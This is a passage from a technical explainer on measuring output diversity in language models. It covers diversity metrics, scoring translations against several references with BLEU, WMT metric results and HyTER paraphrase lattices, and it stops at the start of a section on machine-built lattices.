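# Supervising tasks that have many acceptable answers without losing output diversity

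## What is an acceptable set, and how is output diversity measured?

Output diversity is the variety among a language model's answers. It matters because most requests have more than one good answer, while training usually supplies a single example answer or a single number for how good an answer was. Determining whether that mismatch narrows what models produce requires first defining which answers count as good and what makes a set of answers varied.

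The French sentence "Il pleut des cordes" has several acceptable English translations, including "It's pouring", "It is raining heavily", "It's bucketing down" and, in a children's book, "It's raining cats and dogs". "It is raining ropes" is literal but wrong, and "It rained hard" has the wrong tense. A request for advice, such as "My flatmate never washes up. What should I do?", can also have several acceptable answers. The person could raise it over dinner, propose a rota, buy a second set of plates and stop sharing, or, if the lease ends next month, put up with it. Throwing the plates away is bad advice, and a paragraph on descaling dishwashers doesn't answer the question.

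The acceptable set for a prompt (the text that a user gives the model) contains all the answers that a competent judge would accept. Competent judges disagree about some answers, but in both examples some answers clearly belong in the set and others clearly don't. The good translations all mean roughly the same thing and vary in wording, while the pieces of advice recommend different actions, so someone who only ever heard about rotas would miss other acceptable options.

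### Policies, references and rewards

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, so for each prompt the model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, called the policy. Sampling draws an answer from this distribution at random, one token at a time, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

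Two common settings, temperature and top-p, change how tokens are sampled without changing the model itself. The model computes a raw score z for each token, and the sampler makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. When T is near zero, the sampler almost always picks the top-scoring token, and at high temperatures the probabilities become more equal. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that raising the temperature always lowers the chance that two draws of the next token coincide, unless all the scores are equal. Top-p keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach probability p.

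Training does. The base model is what exists after pretraining on a large body of text and before anything else. A reference is an example answer, which developers can use for training or for scoring. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to give high probability to references. Preference tuning works from comparisons instead: people, or another model, look at two answers and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on those comparisons, so that it turns any prompt and answer into a single number, and then adjust the policy to earn high numbers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, write the quantity to maximise as

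R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where RM(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy has drifted from the model with which reinforcement learning began, here the SFT model, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities over the policy's own answers. The strength β sets the price of drifting; Kirk and colleagues used 0.05. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly, with the tie to the starting policy built into its formula. A reward can also come from references: a closeness reward grows with an output's similarity to one or more of them, for instance by BLEU, a score that counts shared word sequences.

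### Diversity of what set?

Every diversity measure scores a set of outputs, and the choice of set matters as much as the choice of measure. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts, scored each set of 16 and averaged the scores. This measures diversity within a prompt, which is the kind relevant to the flatmate question. They also pooled one output from each prompt and scored the pool. This measures diversity across prompts, which falls when a model gives every answer the same tone and structure whatever the question.

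Diversity across models is separate from diversity within each model. Ten models might each offer a wide range of advice, but all the same range. Or each might always give the same advice, but different advice from the other nine, so a person who uses only one model gets no variety even though society as a whole does. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases using three scales from ecology: the variety within each model, the variety between the models' average answers, and the variety of all the models' answers pooled together.

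### Measures of wording

The simplest measures count word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n words, and distinct-n divides the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs by the total number of n-grams. Self-BLEU scores each output using all the others as references, then averages the results. A high value means the outputs share much of their wording.

*Describing like Humans* (Wang and Chan, 2019) gives an example in which Self-BLEU fails to distinguish a varied set of image captions from a repetitive one. The first set contains "zebras grazing grass", "grazing grass" and "zebras grazing", while the second contains "zebras grazing" three times. Both get the maximum self-similarity of 1.0, because BLEU pools the n-grams of all the other captions and every phrase appears somewhere in the pool. Distinct-2 does separate the sets, scoring the first 0.5 and the second 0.33. But the procedure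 in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) deletes duplicate outputs before counting, which would reduce the second set to a single caption with a perfect distinct-2 of 1.0. Distinct-n also tends to be lower for long texts, because they reuse common phrases. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number expected in a random draw of the same length.

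Corrections of this sort do not account for meaning. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give two sets of replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One includes "Pretty much everything" and "Nothing, really", and the other includes "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". The wording varies in both sets, but what the replies assert varies only in the first. Tevet and Berant had crowd workers write many such sets, all with varied wording but with either high or low variety of content. Neural similarity models separated the two kinds of set better than n-gram measures, which did poorly, and human raters did much better than either. N-gram measures did closely follow changes in temperature, from which Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes form and not meaning. They used models such as GPT-2,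 so this may not hold to the same degree for recent ones.

### Measures of meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs.

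Similarity scores are easy to misread. Schaeffer and colleagues took model responses to the same prompt and kept pairs that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, while responses to unrelated prompts had a median of about 0.11. An average similarity of 0.7 may therefore sound like near-repetition even when the answers have nothing in common except the question.

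Mean embedding distance also performs poorly in the most systematic comparison so far, *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026). The paper splits diversity into variety (how many categories the texts fall into), balance (how evenly they are spread across the categories) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). Su and colleagues built series of datasets in which only one of the three increased, and checked whether 21 measures increased with it. On Wikipedia sentences, the average correlation for mean embedding distance was about half its value on simulated data, and they advise against using it. Its performance also depended on the embedding model. With one model it was weak on both variety and balance, and with another it was strong on balance but still weak on variety. The datasets held 10,000 sentences, so the ranking of measures may not carry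 over to sets of 16 answers to one question, but the dependence on the embedding model probably does.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into a count. As Friedman and Dieng define it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), one puts the similarity of every pair of n outputs into a square table, divides by n, and computes the eigenvalues λ, which add up to one and give the weight of each independent direction in which the outputs differ. The score is

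exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi score equals 1 when all n outputs are the same and n when no two have anything in common. It reflects added variety more clearly than the average distance between answers, which rises less and less as the number of kinds of answer grows. With two, four and eight equally common and wholly unlike kinds, the expected distance between two answers rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score rises from 2 to 4 to 8.

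The Vendi score does not correct for the scale of the embedding similarities. Sixteen answers with sixteen different ideas score about 3.9 if every pair has a similarity of 0.7. The result also depends on the formula. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of formulas that give more or less weight to common items. For one collection of 73 website designs, *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports 12.0 effective designs by a Vendi score, and 8.0 or 6.0 by two formulas applied to groups of similar sites sized by hand. Each of these measures can be used to compare collections if the method stays fixed, but none gives the true number of effective designs.

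### Collision probability and the effective number of answers

Collision probability needs the least machinery. Suppose a policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that two independent samples are the same answer is

C = 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

Dividing 1 by 0.38, the sum of the squared probabilities, gives 2.63. This is the effective number of answers, meaning the policy is as varied as one with 2.63 equally likely answers. Three answers with probability one third each give exactly 3. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 1.23. That policy can still produce three answers, but most users would only ever see the first.

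In practice, one estimates C from samples as the share of pairs that match. If 16 samples split into groups of eight, five and three identical answers, then 41 of the 120 pairs match, for an estimate of 0.34. Exact matching doesn't work for stories, because no two samples are identical. One can instead group the answers by meaning first, which requires judging what counts as the same answer, or replace exact matching with a similarity score between 0 and 1 and take its expected value. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses both the exact and the similarity version.

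The effective number depends mostly on the common answers, because its formula squares the probabilities. If a policy's answer probabilities change from 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to three equal shares, the policy has lost an answer, but its effective number rises from 2.38 to 3. Srivastava found the same effect in a trained model, for words instead of whole answers. After nine rounds of training GPT-2 on its own output, a text of fixed length contained 24% fewer different words, but the effective number of words had nearly doubled because the most frequent words had become less dominant. When minority views or unusual advice matter, a count of distinct answers is also needed.

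### What a fall in diversity can mean

In the earlier example with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, if training removes the third answer and shares out its probability in proportion between the other two, the effective number falls from 2.63 to 1.88. The fall is the same whether the third answer was "It is raining ropes", whose removal improves the model, or "It's bucketing down", a good answer that the model has now lost.

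When measured diversity falls, the cause is often at least partly that there are fewer wrong answers, because errors are varied. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that a random set of sentences can look diverse in both form and content. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only outputs that pass a quality check. They used 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program is valid if it runs without error on a set of test inputs, and two programs are the same if they return the same results. The base model looked the most diverse by embedding distance, though very few of its programs were valid. Their simplest score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number sampled. They also define a pairwise score for programs, which needs some care because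 it treats a working program and a broken one as fully different. If eight of sixteen samples crash and the other eight do exactly the same thing, the pairwise score is 0.53, even though the set contains only one distinct valid program.

When a question has many good answers, the most important loss of diversity is a drop in the number of distinct correct answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) isolate this loss in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by computing embedding distance twice, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones. If diversity also falls among the correct outputs, the removal of errors cannot explain that fall. Its share of the total fall ranged from under 10% on one coding benchmark to 83% on an instruction-following test. The method requires answers that a program can check, so it does not directly measure diversity in advice or stories.

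The remaining possibility is that the model keeps its range of wording but loses its range of ideas. On a set of story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in a later one while embedding distance dropped from 0.54 to 0.20, which means the later model was expressing the same ideas in different words. Measured by wording alone, diversity would have appeared to increase. In the programming tasks, by contrast, Shypula and colleagues associate preference tuning with less variety in the text and structure of programs but no loss of variety in what the programs do. How much these changes matter depends on the task. For the sentence about rain, only variety of wording is worth having, whereas four phrasings of "propose a rota" amount to one piece of advice.

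### Less diverse than what?

Saying that a model is "less diverse" requires a baseline, which is usually the base model. That baseline is suitable for measuring what training changed, but it is a poor standard for how varied a model ought to be, because some of the variety in its outputs comes from mistakes. The comparison also depends on the sampling settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 to keep the comparison controlled, although the recommended temperature for their base model is 1.0.

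Human answers are a more natural standard, but they are harder to obtain. Schaeffer and colleagues note that "time is a river" is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so models that keep producing it might have collapsed or might be accurately reproducing what people say. People asked to complete "as busy as a" will also often give the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three prompts from crowd workers, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline.

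Where good data on a population exist, as for opinion surveys, Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the population's. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as the people it stands for, and a ratio below 1 means that its answers are more spread out than theirs. Before fine-tuning, their four models had median ratios between 0.74 and 1.64 against human solutions to programming problems. A model can therefore be too diverse for a given purpose, and a fall in diversity can be a correction. The ratio compares only the amount of spread, so one also has to check which answers are most probable. If a population splits 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over three opinions and a model gives the same three in the proportions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the ratio is exactly 1 even though the model's most common opinion is the population's least common.

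## Does scoring against several references reward more of the good answers?

Machine translation researchers faced the problem of multiple acceptable answers long before chatbots existed. Their most widely used automatic score, BLEU, compares a system's output with human translations, called references. It was designed to use several references per sentence, to allow for legitimate differences in wording. But references are expensive, so most evaluations use only one.

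### How BLEU scores a translation

For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes a precision pₙ, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty BP:

BLEU = BP · exp(¼ · Σ log pₙ)

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, an output of one safe word could get a perfect score. BLEU also clips its counts, so an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "it" once, the output "it it it it" gets one match, not four.

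BLEU normally adds up its counts over a whole test set. On a single sentence, if any precision is zero, the score is zero, so evaluators who score sentences separately add a small correction called smoothing. The examples below avoid this by using only single words and pairs of words.

Suppose the only reference for "Il pleut des cordes" is "it is raining heavily", and a system outputs the correct translation "it is bucketing down". Two of its four words and one of its three word pairs match the reference, so it scores √(1/2 × 1/3) = 0.41. The wrong translation "it is raining ropes" scores higher, at √(3/4 × 2/3) = 0.71, because it matches three words and two pairs. Adding "it is bucketing down" as a second reference raises the correct translation's score to 1 and leaves the wrong one's at 0.71.

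### Three ways to combine references

Standard BLEU pools the references. It gives credit for an n-gram that occurs in any of them, up to the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference, and compares the output's length with the closest reference length. One could also score the output against each reference separately and take the maximum or the average. The table shows all three methods with the references "it is raining heavily", "it is raining hard" and "it is bucketing down".

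| Output | Pooled | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is raining heavily (right, listed) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.705 |
| it is bucketing down (right, listed) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.605 |
| it is raining ropes (wrong) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.607 |
| it is pouring (right, not listed) | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.414 |

Pooling and the maximum give full marks to any listed answer, however unusual, because a perfect match with one reference is enough. Averaging favors outputs that resemble many of the references. Because two of the three references say "raining", the wrong translation scores slightly higher under averaging than a correct one that is on the list. This could be more serious for advice or contested questions than for translation, because averaging would mark down a good answer simply for being in the minority.

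Pooling lets an output collect matches from different references, a weakness that taking the maximum doesn't have. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives "This did not bother anybody" and "Nobody was bothered by this" as two ways to say the same thing. With both as references, "Nobody was not bothered by this", which means the opposite, scores 0.71 by the maximum and 0.77 by pooling, because pooling also counts the match with "not" in the first reference.

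None of the three methods raises the score of "it is pouring", a good translation that is missing from the references. How much extra references help therefore depends on how many good answers they cover and whether they include the ones that systems produce.

### More references or different references?

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested this on the 22 English-to-German systems entered in the news translation task at WMT 2019. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, also runs competitions in translation and in evaluating translations. The test set had 1,997 sentences with one reference each, and WMT had already collected human ratings of the systems.

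Freitag and colleagues had professional linguists produce three more sets of references. One was a second ordinary translation. The other two were paraphrases, one of the original reference and one of the new translation, written by different linguists. In a trial on 100 sentences, the paraphrasers made only minor changes, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to ask for as much change as possible without altering the meaning, using synonyms and new sentence structures. For example, one ordinary German translation of the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" keeps the English order, while one of the paraphrases says, in effect, that the problems in Harlem's churches are making the bells of St. Martin's fall silent.

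They then ranked the 22 systems by BLEU with each set of references and compared each ranking with the human ranking. Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| References used for BLEU | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
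| Original reference | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Second ordinary translation | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Both ordinary translations, pooled | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases, pooled | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| All four, pooled | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A single paraphrased reference did at least as well as all four references together. The differences look tiny, partly because some of the 22 systems were so much better than others that almost any score could tell them apart. Kendall's correlation is easier to interpret here because it reflects how many of the 231 pairs of systems were ranked in the wrong order. That number was about 32 with the original reference, 29 with all four references together, and 24 with the single paraphrase.

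The effect was clearer among the best systems. With the original reference, the system that human raters had placed fourth got the highest BLEU score. With the paraphrase of that reference, BLEU ranked the top seven systems in the same order as the raters did, apart from ties. The paraphrase also raised the correlation with human ratings for most of the other automatic scores that Freitag and colleagues tried. On the previous year's systems, it raised BLEU's Kendall correlation from 0.75 to 0.91.

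Human raters gave the paraphrases slightly lower marks for accuracy, with 81.8 out of 100 for the paraphrase of the original and 85.3 for the original itself, so the paraphrases were not simply better translations. Freitag and colleagues also built a composite set from the highest-rated of the four references for each sentence. Its accuracy rating was 95.3, but its correlations were no higher than those of the single paraphrase.

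### Translationese

Freitag and colleagues attribute this to a style that ordinary translations share. Translators tend to work phrase by phrase, so their translations keep traces of the source language in word order, sentence structure and choice of words, which linguists call translationese. BLEU scores a system that matches the reference's style higher than one that writes more natural German.

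Two professional translations of a sentence are therefore less independent than they seem. They may differ in some words, but they usually follow the same English sentence structure, and the second adds few of the n-grams that a more natural translation would contain. Adding paraphrases to the pool doesn't help much either. Most of the n-grams that an output shares with a paraphrase also appear in an ordinary translation, so the pooled counts hardly change and the ordinary translations still dominate the score.

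The matched n-grams support this account. For the best system, the four-token sequence that most often matched the original references was the German for ", he said.", which matched 28 times. With the paraphrases, the most common matches were sequences such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake", which carry the content of the sentence. BLEU scores fell from over 40 to about 15, but the remaining matches were more informative.

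Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems. Human raters preferred the two that used extra techniques that make the output more natural. BLEU ranked the three systems wrongly with every set of references that included ordinary translations, and correctly with both sets made up only of paraphrases. With the paraphrases, each system scored only 0.2 to 0.4 points above the next, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the results for the 22 systems. It also suggests that researchers may have seen BLEU go down and discarded methods that improved translation.

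These results come from ranking systems over nearly 2,000 sentences, where errors on single sentences can cancel out, but a closeness reward has to score one answer at a time. A paraphrase used as a reference may share few n-grams with any output and still rank systems well, yet give a noisy reward for a particular good answer.

### Paraphrases written by a machine

If human paraphrases are useful but expensive, a model could write paraphrases instead. Bawden and colleagues trained paraphrasing models on about 20 million sentences and used them to write up to 20 additional references per sentence for scoring the WMT 2019 systems that translated into English. Some models were designed to vary the meaning representation or syntax of their paraphrases, while a simpler one sampled words at random from the more probable choices.

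The extra references usually helped, but not by much. With five paraphrases from the random sampler, the correlation between BLEU and human ratings of systems rose by an average of 0.024 over the language pairs. By comparison, the best metrics entered at WMT that year beat single-reference BLEU by an average of 0.079. Most of the gain came from the first added paraphrase, and going from 5 to 10 or 20 brought no improvement.

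More varied paraphrases generally gave larger gains. Accuracy mattered less, since the random sampler was rated the least accurate of the methods that people checked but was still the best of the methods that aimed for variety. However, Bawden and colleagues got the largest average gain for ranking systems from much less varied paraphrases, which they forced to include word sequences that most of the better systems had used and the reference lacked. Evaluators couldn't normally use this method, because it requires seeing the outputs and knowing which systems are good, but the result shows that references help most when they cover the answers that systems give.

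Bawden and colleagues also tested BLEU on pairs of translations that human raters had ranked, which is closer to how a reward is used. They measured how often extra references changed which translation scored higher. Adding five human paraphrases, written to be as different as possible, corrected the order in 8.3% of comparisons and made a correct order wrong in 6.5%. The new references shared n-grams with bad translations as well as good ones. Bawden and colleagues conclude that BLEU is inherently limited in how well it can use several references.

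That limit is not surprising, because a single sentence may have billions of acceptable translations. Bawden and colleagues cite HyTER, an earlier project to write down every acceptable translation, as evidence for this. Five or twenty references are a tiny sample, and BLEU can only extend it by recombining the words in those references.

### References for open-ended requests

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that BLEU did surprisingly well on general requests to a chatbot, even though good answers to them share less wording. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They left out ties, had several language models write reference answers, and counted how often the user had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score, which would happen half the time by chance.

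BLEU with five references agreed with users in 74.2% of cases, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Chang and colleagues also tested two reward models. The one with 8 billion parameters agreed with users in 76.7% of cases. For the one with 27 billion, the paper's introduction gives 75.6% and its results section gives 77.6%. The second figure is probably right, because the results section reports the two reward models side by side, but the paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy. BLEU therefore trailed the larger model by either 1.4 or 3.4 percentage points. With 889 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU was close to the reward models whichever figure is right.

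The source of the references mattered more than their number. A single reference from a strong model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, gave over 72% agreement, and using five added at most about two points. A single reference from a very small model gave 60.9%, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a strong model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored.

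Chang and colleagues' examples suggest that BLEU works at all here because it rewards facts and formats that any good answer would share. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer gave 6.1 billion in both languages, and the worse one gave 5.1 billion in English only. The reference also gave 6.1 billion in both languages, so the better answer scored 0.18 and the worse one 0.10.

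This is good evidence that closeness to a reference can separate better answers from worse ones when they differ in accuracy or in following instructions, but much weaker evidence that BLEU gives fair credit to different good answers. If all five references for the flatmate question propose a rota, BLEU will probably favour an answer that proposes a rota over one that proposes separate plates. This would barely affect an agreement rate measured over mixed prompts. References from five language models may also share a style or a favourite answer, as professional translations share translationese, in which case five would cover little more than one. Chang and colleagues went on to train models with BLEU as the reward, which is a different test from measuring agreement.

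### How researchers evaluate translation now

Learned metrics such as COMET are neural networks trained on past human ratings, and like most newer metrics, they don't count shared n-grams. Some versions take the source, the output and a reference, and others take only the source and the output. Evaluators also ask general language models to grade translations. A reference-free metric can in principle give full credit to a translation that nobody listed, because the source text determines what the translation should mean.

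The 2025 WMT competition for automatic translation metrics covered 16 language pairs, 14 of them with references. People rated only the half of the inputs that the translation systems had translated most differently. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the metrics' agreement with human ratings as two forms of pairwise accuracy, one for ranking whole systems and one for ranking individual translations of the same text.

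| Metric | Uses a reference? | Systems | Individual translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as grader | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER, a prompted reasoning model | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| chrF, which counts shared character sequences | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Language models were best at ranking translation systems, and GPT-4.1 did this without a reference. For individual translations, simple comparisons with a reference did best, unlike in recent years. Lavie and colleagues say they can't fully explain this. The texts were longer and harder than before and covered a wider range of languages. TASER gives the cleanest comparison because it was run both with and without a reference. It did better with one on both measures, especially for individual translations, so references evidently still provide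 information that a strong model doesn't get from the source alone.

Reference bias also persists. Lavie and colleagues used human ratings of the references to compare five language pairs in which the reference beat every system with three in which it ranked around the middle. BLEU's agreement with human rankings of systems was 0.15 lower in the pairs with weaker references, and agreement fell by similar amounts for other metrics that compare strings or embeddings. For COMET-22, it fell by only 0.04. Several reference-free graders improved by between 0.11 and 0.20, which suggests that those three pairs, with Russian, Chinese and German as the target languages, were otherwise easier to grade. If so, the weaker references reduced BLEU's agreement by more than 0.15.

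Learned metrics bring a different bias, because developers now tune translation systems to score well on them. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that had probably been tuned this way, COMET-22's agreement on systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at about 0.77. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favour systems that generate many candidates and choose one using a quality metric or by its similarity to the others. WMT therefore treats its human ranking as the official one.

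In 2026, as in 2025, references were optional inputs for the evaluation task. Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators, according to the title of the 2026 findings paper as listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. WMT also changed how it makes references. In 2025 professional translators wrote them from scratch, but the new ones are corrected machine translations or selections from automatically generated candidates (WMT, 2026). This costs less, but a corrected machine translation probably keeps much of its original wording, so metrics that use it may favour systems that write like the one that produced the draft.

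## Can all the acceptable answers be written down?

Extra references help only if they cover the answers that systems give, so one could try to write down every acceptable answer. There can be billions of acceptable translations of a sentence, too many to list one by one, but most combine the same few choices in different ways, and a network can store the choices without listing the combinations. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) built such networks for 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences. They argued that scores like BLEU measure distance well enough and fail only because they have too few references. Given the full set, a translation's score would be the number of edits it needed to match an acceptable answer, which would be zero for a perfect translation.

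### Building a lattice

A paraphrase lattice is a network of words and phrases in which every path from start to end should be an acceptable answer. With Dreyer and Marcu's tool, an annotator builds a lattice up from short phrases. For the Spanish "el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi", the annotator first types English equivalents of "primer ministro", such as "prime-minister", "PM", "prime minister", "head of government" and "premier". The tool stores these as a card. Another card holds "Italian", and another holds "Silvio Berlusconi" and "Berlusconi".

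Cards can contain other cards. The card for "el primer ministro italiano" has two patterns, "the Italian [prime minister]" and "the [prime minister] of Italy", where the brackets stand for anything on the prime minister card. The card for the whole phrase has three patterns: the name before the title with a comma between them, and the title before the name with or without a comma.

The number of paths comes from adding alternatives and multiplying successive choices. The title has 2 × 5 = 10 versions and the name has 2, so the whole phrase has 3 × 10 × 2 = 60. The annotator needed only 13 entries to produce all 60. A sentence with ten independent choices of ten options each would have ten billion paths.

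Several annotators worked on each sentence, and Dreyer and Marcu merged the annotators' networks in two ways. In their example, one annotator's network has "the level of approval" or "the approval rate", then "was", then "close to" or "practically", then "zero". The other network also has "was" and "zero", but its options are "the approval level" or "the approval rate", and "close to" or "about equal to". Each network has four paths, one of which appears in both. A plain union keeps every path from either network, seven in total.

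Merging by source phrase goes further by adding paths that neither annotator's network contained. Annotators link each piece of their network to the foreign words it translates, so the tool can pool two annotators' options for the same words if the two pieces share at least one path. That gives three subjects and three ways to say "close to", or nine paths. The two new ones are "the approval level was practically zero" and "the level of approval was about equal to zero".

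### Scoring against billions of paths

The HyTER score of an output x is the smallest number of edits that turns it into some path y, divided by the length of that path:

HyTER(x) = edits(x, nearest y) / number of words in nearest y

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word. The full version can also move words a short distance for a penalty, but this didn't consistently improve the results. Every path gets a perfect score of 0, however unusual it is.

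A small lattice for "Il pleut des cordes" might let "it is" lead to "raining heavily", "raining hard", "bucketing down" or "pouring". "It is pouring" then gets a perfect score. "It is raining ropes" needs one replacement to become "it is raining heavily", so it scores 1/4 = 0.25. But "it is tipping down", a correct translation, also needs one replacement to become "it is bucketing down" and scores 0.25 too, so edit distance treats a good answer that the annotators forgot much like a bad one.

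The program doesn't have to compare the output with each path separately, because paths share their parts. In the approval example, nine routes lead to the point just before "zero". If several routes reach that point having matched the same number of the output's words, the remaining work is the same for all of them, so the search can keep the one that fits the output best so far and drop the others. The work therefore grows roughly with the length of the output times the number of words in the lattice, not with the number of paths. HyTER also opens a card only when the search reaches it, and explores promising routes first using the standard A* method. Scoring a sentence took 30 milliseconds with one annotator's network and 285 milliseconds with all of them merged.

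### What two hours per sentence buys

The 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences averaged 24 words. Some annotators, native speakers of Arabic or Chinese, worked from the original and took about 2 hours per sentence. Others, native English speakers, worked from a good English translation and took about 2.5 hours. The English speakers built much larger networks, with a median of 140 million paths for the Arabic sentences, compared with 770,000 for the Arabic speakers. When the English speakers could also see three other human translations, their median rose from 140 million to 590 million for Arabic and from 170 million to 7.8 billion for Chinese.

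Merging all annotators' networks by source phrase gave a median of 2.1 × 10¹¹ paths for Arabic and 8.5 × 10¹¹ for Chinese. A plain union of the networks gave 2.1 × 10¹⁰ and 2.6 × 10¹⁰.

Dreyer and Marcu then tested how well different scores separate human translations from machine translations, using 82 sentences per language. They rescaled every score so that 0 was perfect and 100 was worst. They divided the machines' average by the humans' average, so a higher ratio means a clearer separation.

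| Score | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| BLEU, three references | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| TERp, an edit-based score, three references | 1.46 | 1.45 |
| HyTER, merged by source phrase | 1.93 | 1.88 |
| Human graders | 9.57 | 11.12 |

HyTER did better than the other automatic metrics, but its scores were still far from those of human graders. The graders gave the human translations an average error of about 5 points, while HyTER gave them 18 for Arabic and 28 for Chinese. A competent translation should score close to 0.

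HyTER also ranked five Chinese-to-English systems in the same order as people did, which BLEU did not. HyTER's advantage was less consistent on single sentences, which matter most for a reward. Dreyer and Marcu compared each sentence score with HTER, which measures how much a human editor has to change to correct a translation. For Arabic, BLEU with four ordinary references had a slightly higher correlation with HTER (0.68) than HyTER with billions of paths (0.65). For Chinese, HyTER's correlation was higher, at 0.67 compared with 0.61 for BLEU.

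### What the lattices missed

The networks were huge but still incomplete. Dreyer and Marcu compared them with human translations produced independently, which differed from the nearest path in the network by an average of 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. In a 24-word sentence, that is four or five edits for Arabic and about eight for Chinese. They called this "somewhat disappointing". They had expected the gap to be larger for Chinese, because Chinese leaves more unstated and translators have more to decide.

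About half of the edits were trivial. Annotators had not marked words like "the" or "of" as optional, had left out obvious equivalents such as "this" for "that", or had spelled a name differently. Software could probably fix most of these. The other half depended on context. For example, "with" and "and" are interchangeable in some sentences but not in most.

A network can have billions of paths and still miss most translations because a translation has to match a path at every point. Suppose a sentence has 12 places where translators choose between wordings, and at each place the network contains a new translator's choice 95% of the time. The chance that it contains the whole translation is 0.95¹², or 54%. At 90% per place, it is 28%. Adding synonyms at places the network already covers well multiplies the number of paths but hardly changes these odds.

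More annotators may not help much either. Adding a third annotator's network changed the distances by no more than 1%, so Dreyer and Marcu concluded that two or three annotators are enough. But the independent translations were far from the networks, so it seems at least as likely that annotators who use the same tool in the same way miss the same translations.

Lattices can also contain unacceptable paths. Dreyer and Marcu showed three English speakers the 1,836 paths nearest to the human and machine translations, and 90% of the paths were accepted as grammatical by at least one speaker. This test was lenient and covered only grammar, so a fluent path that changed the meaning would have passed.

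### Lattices built by machine

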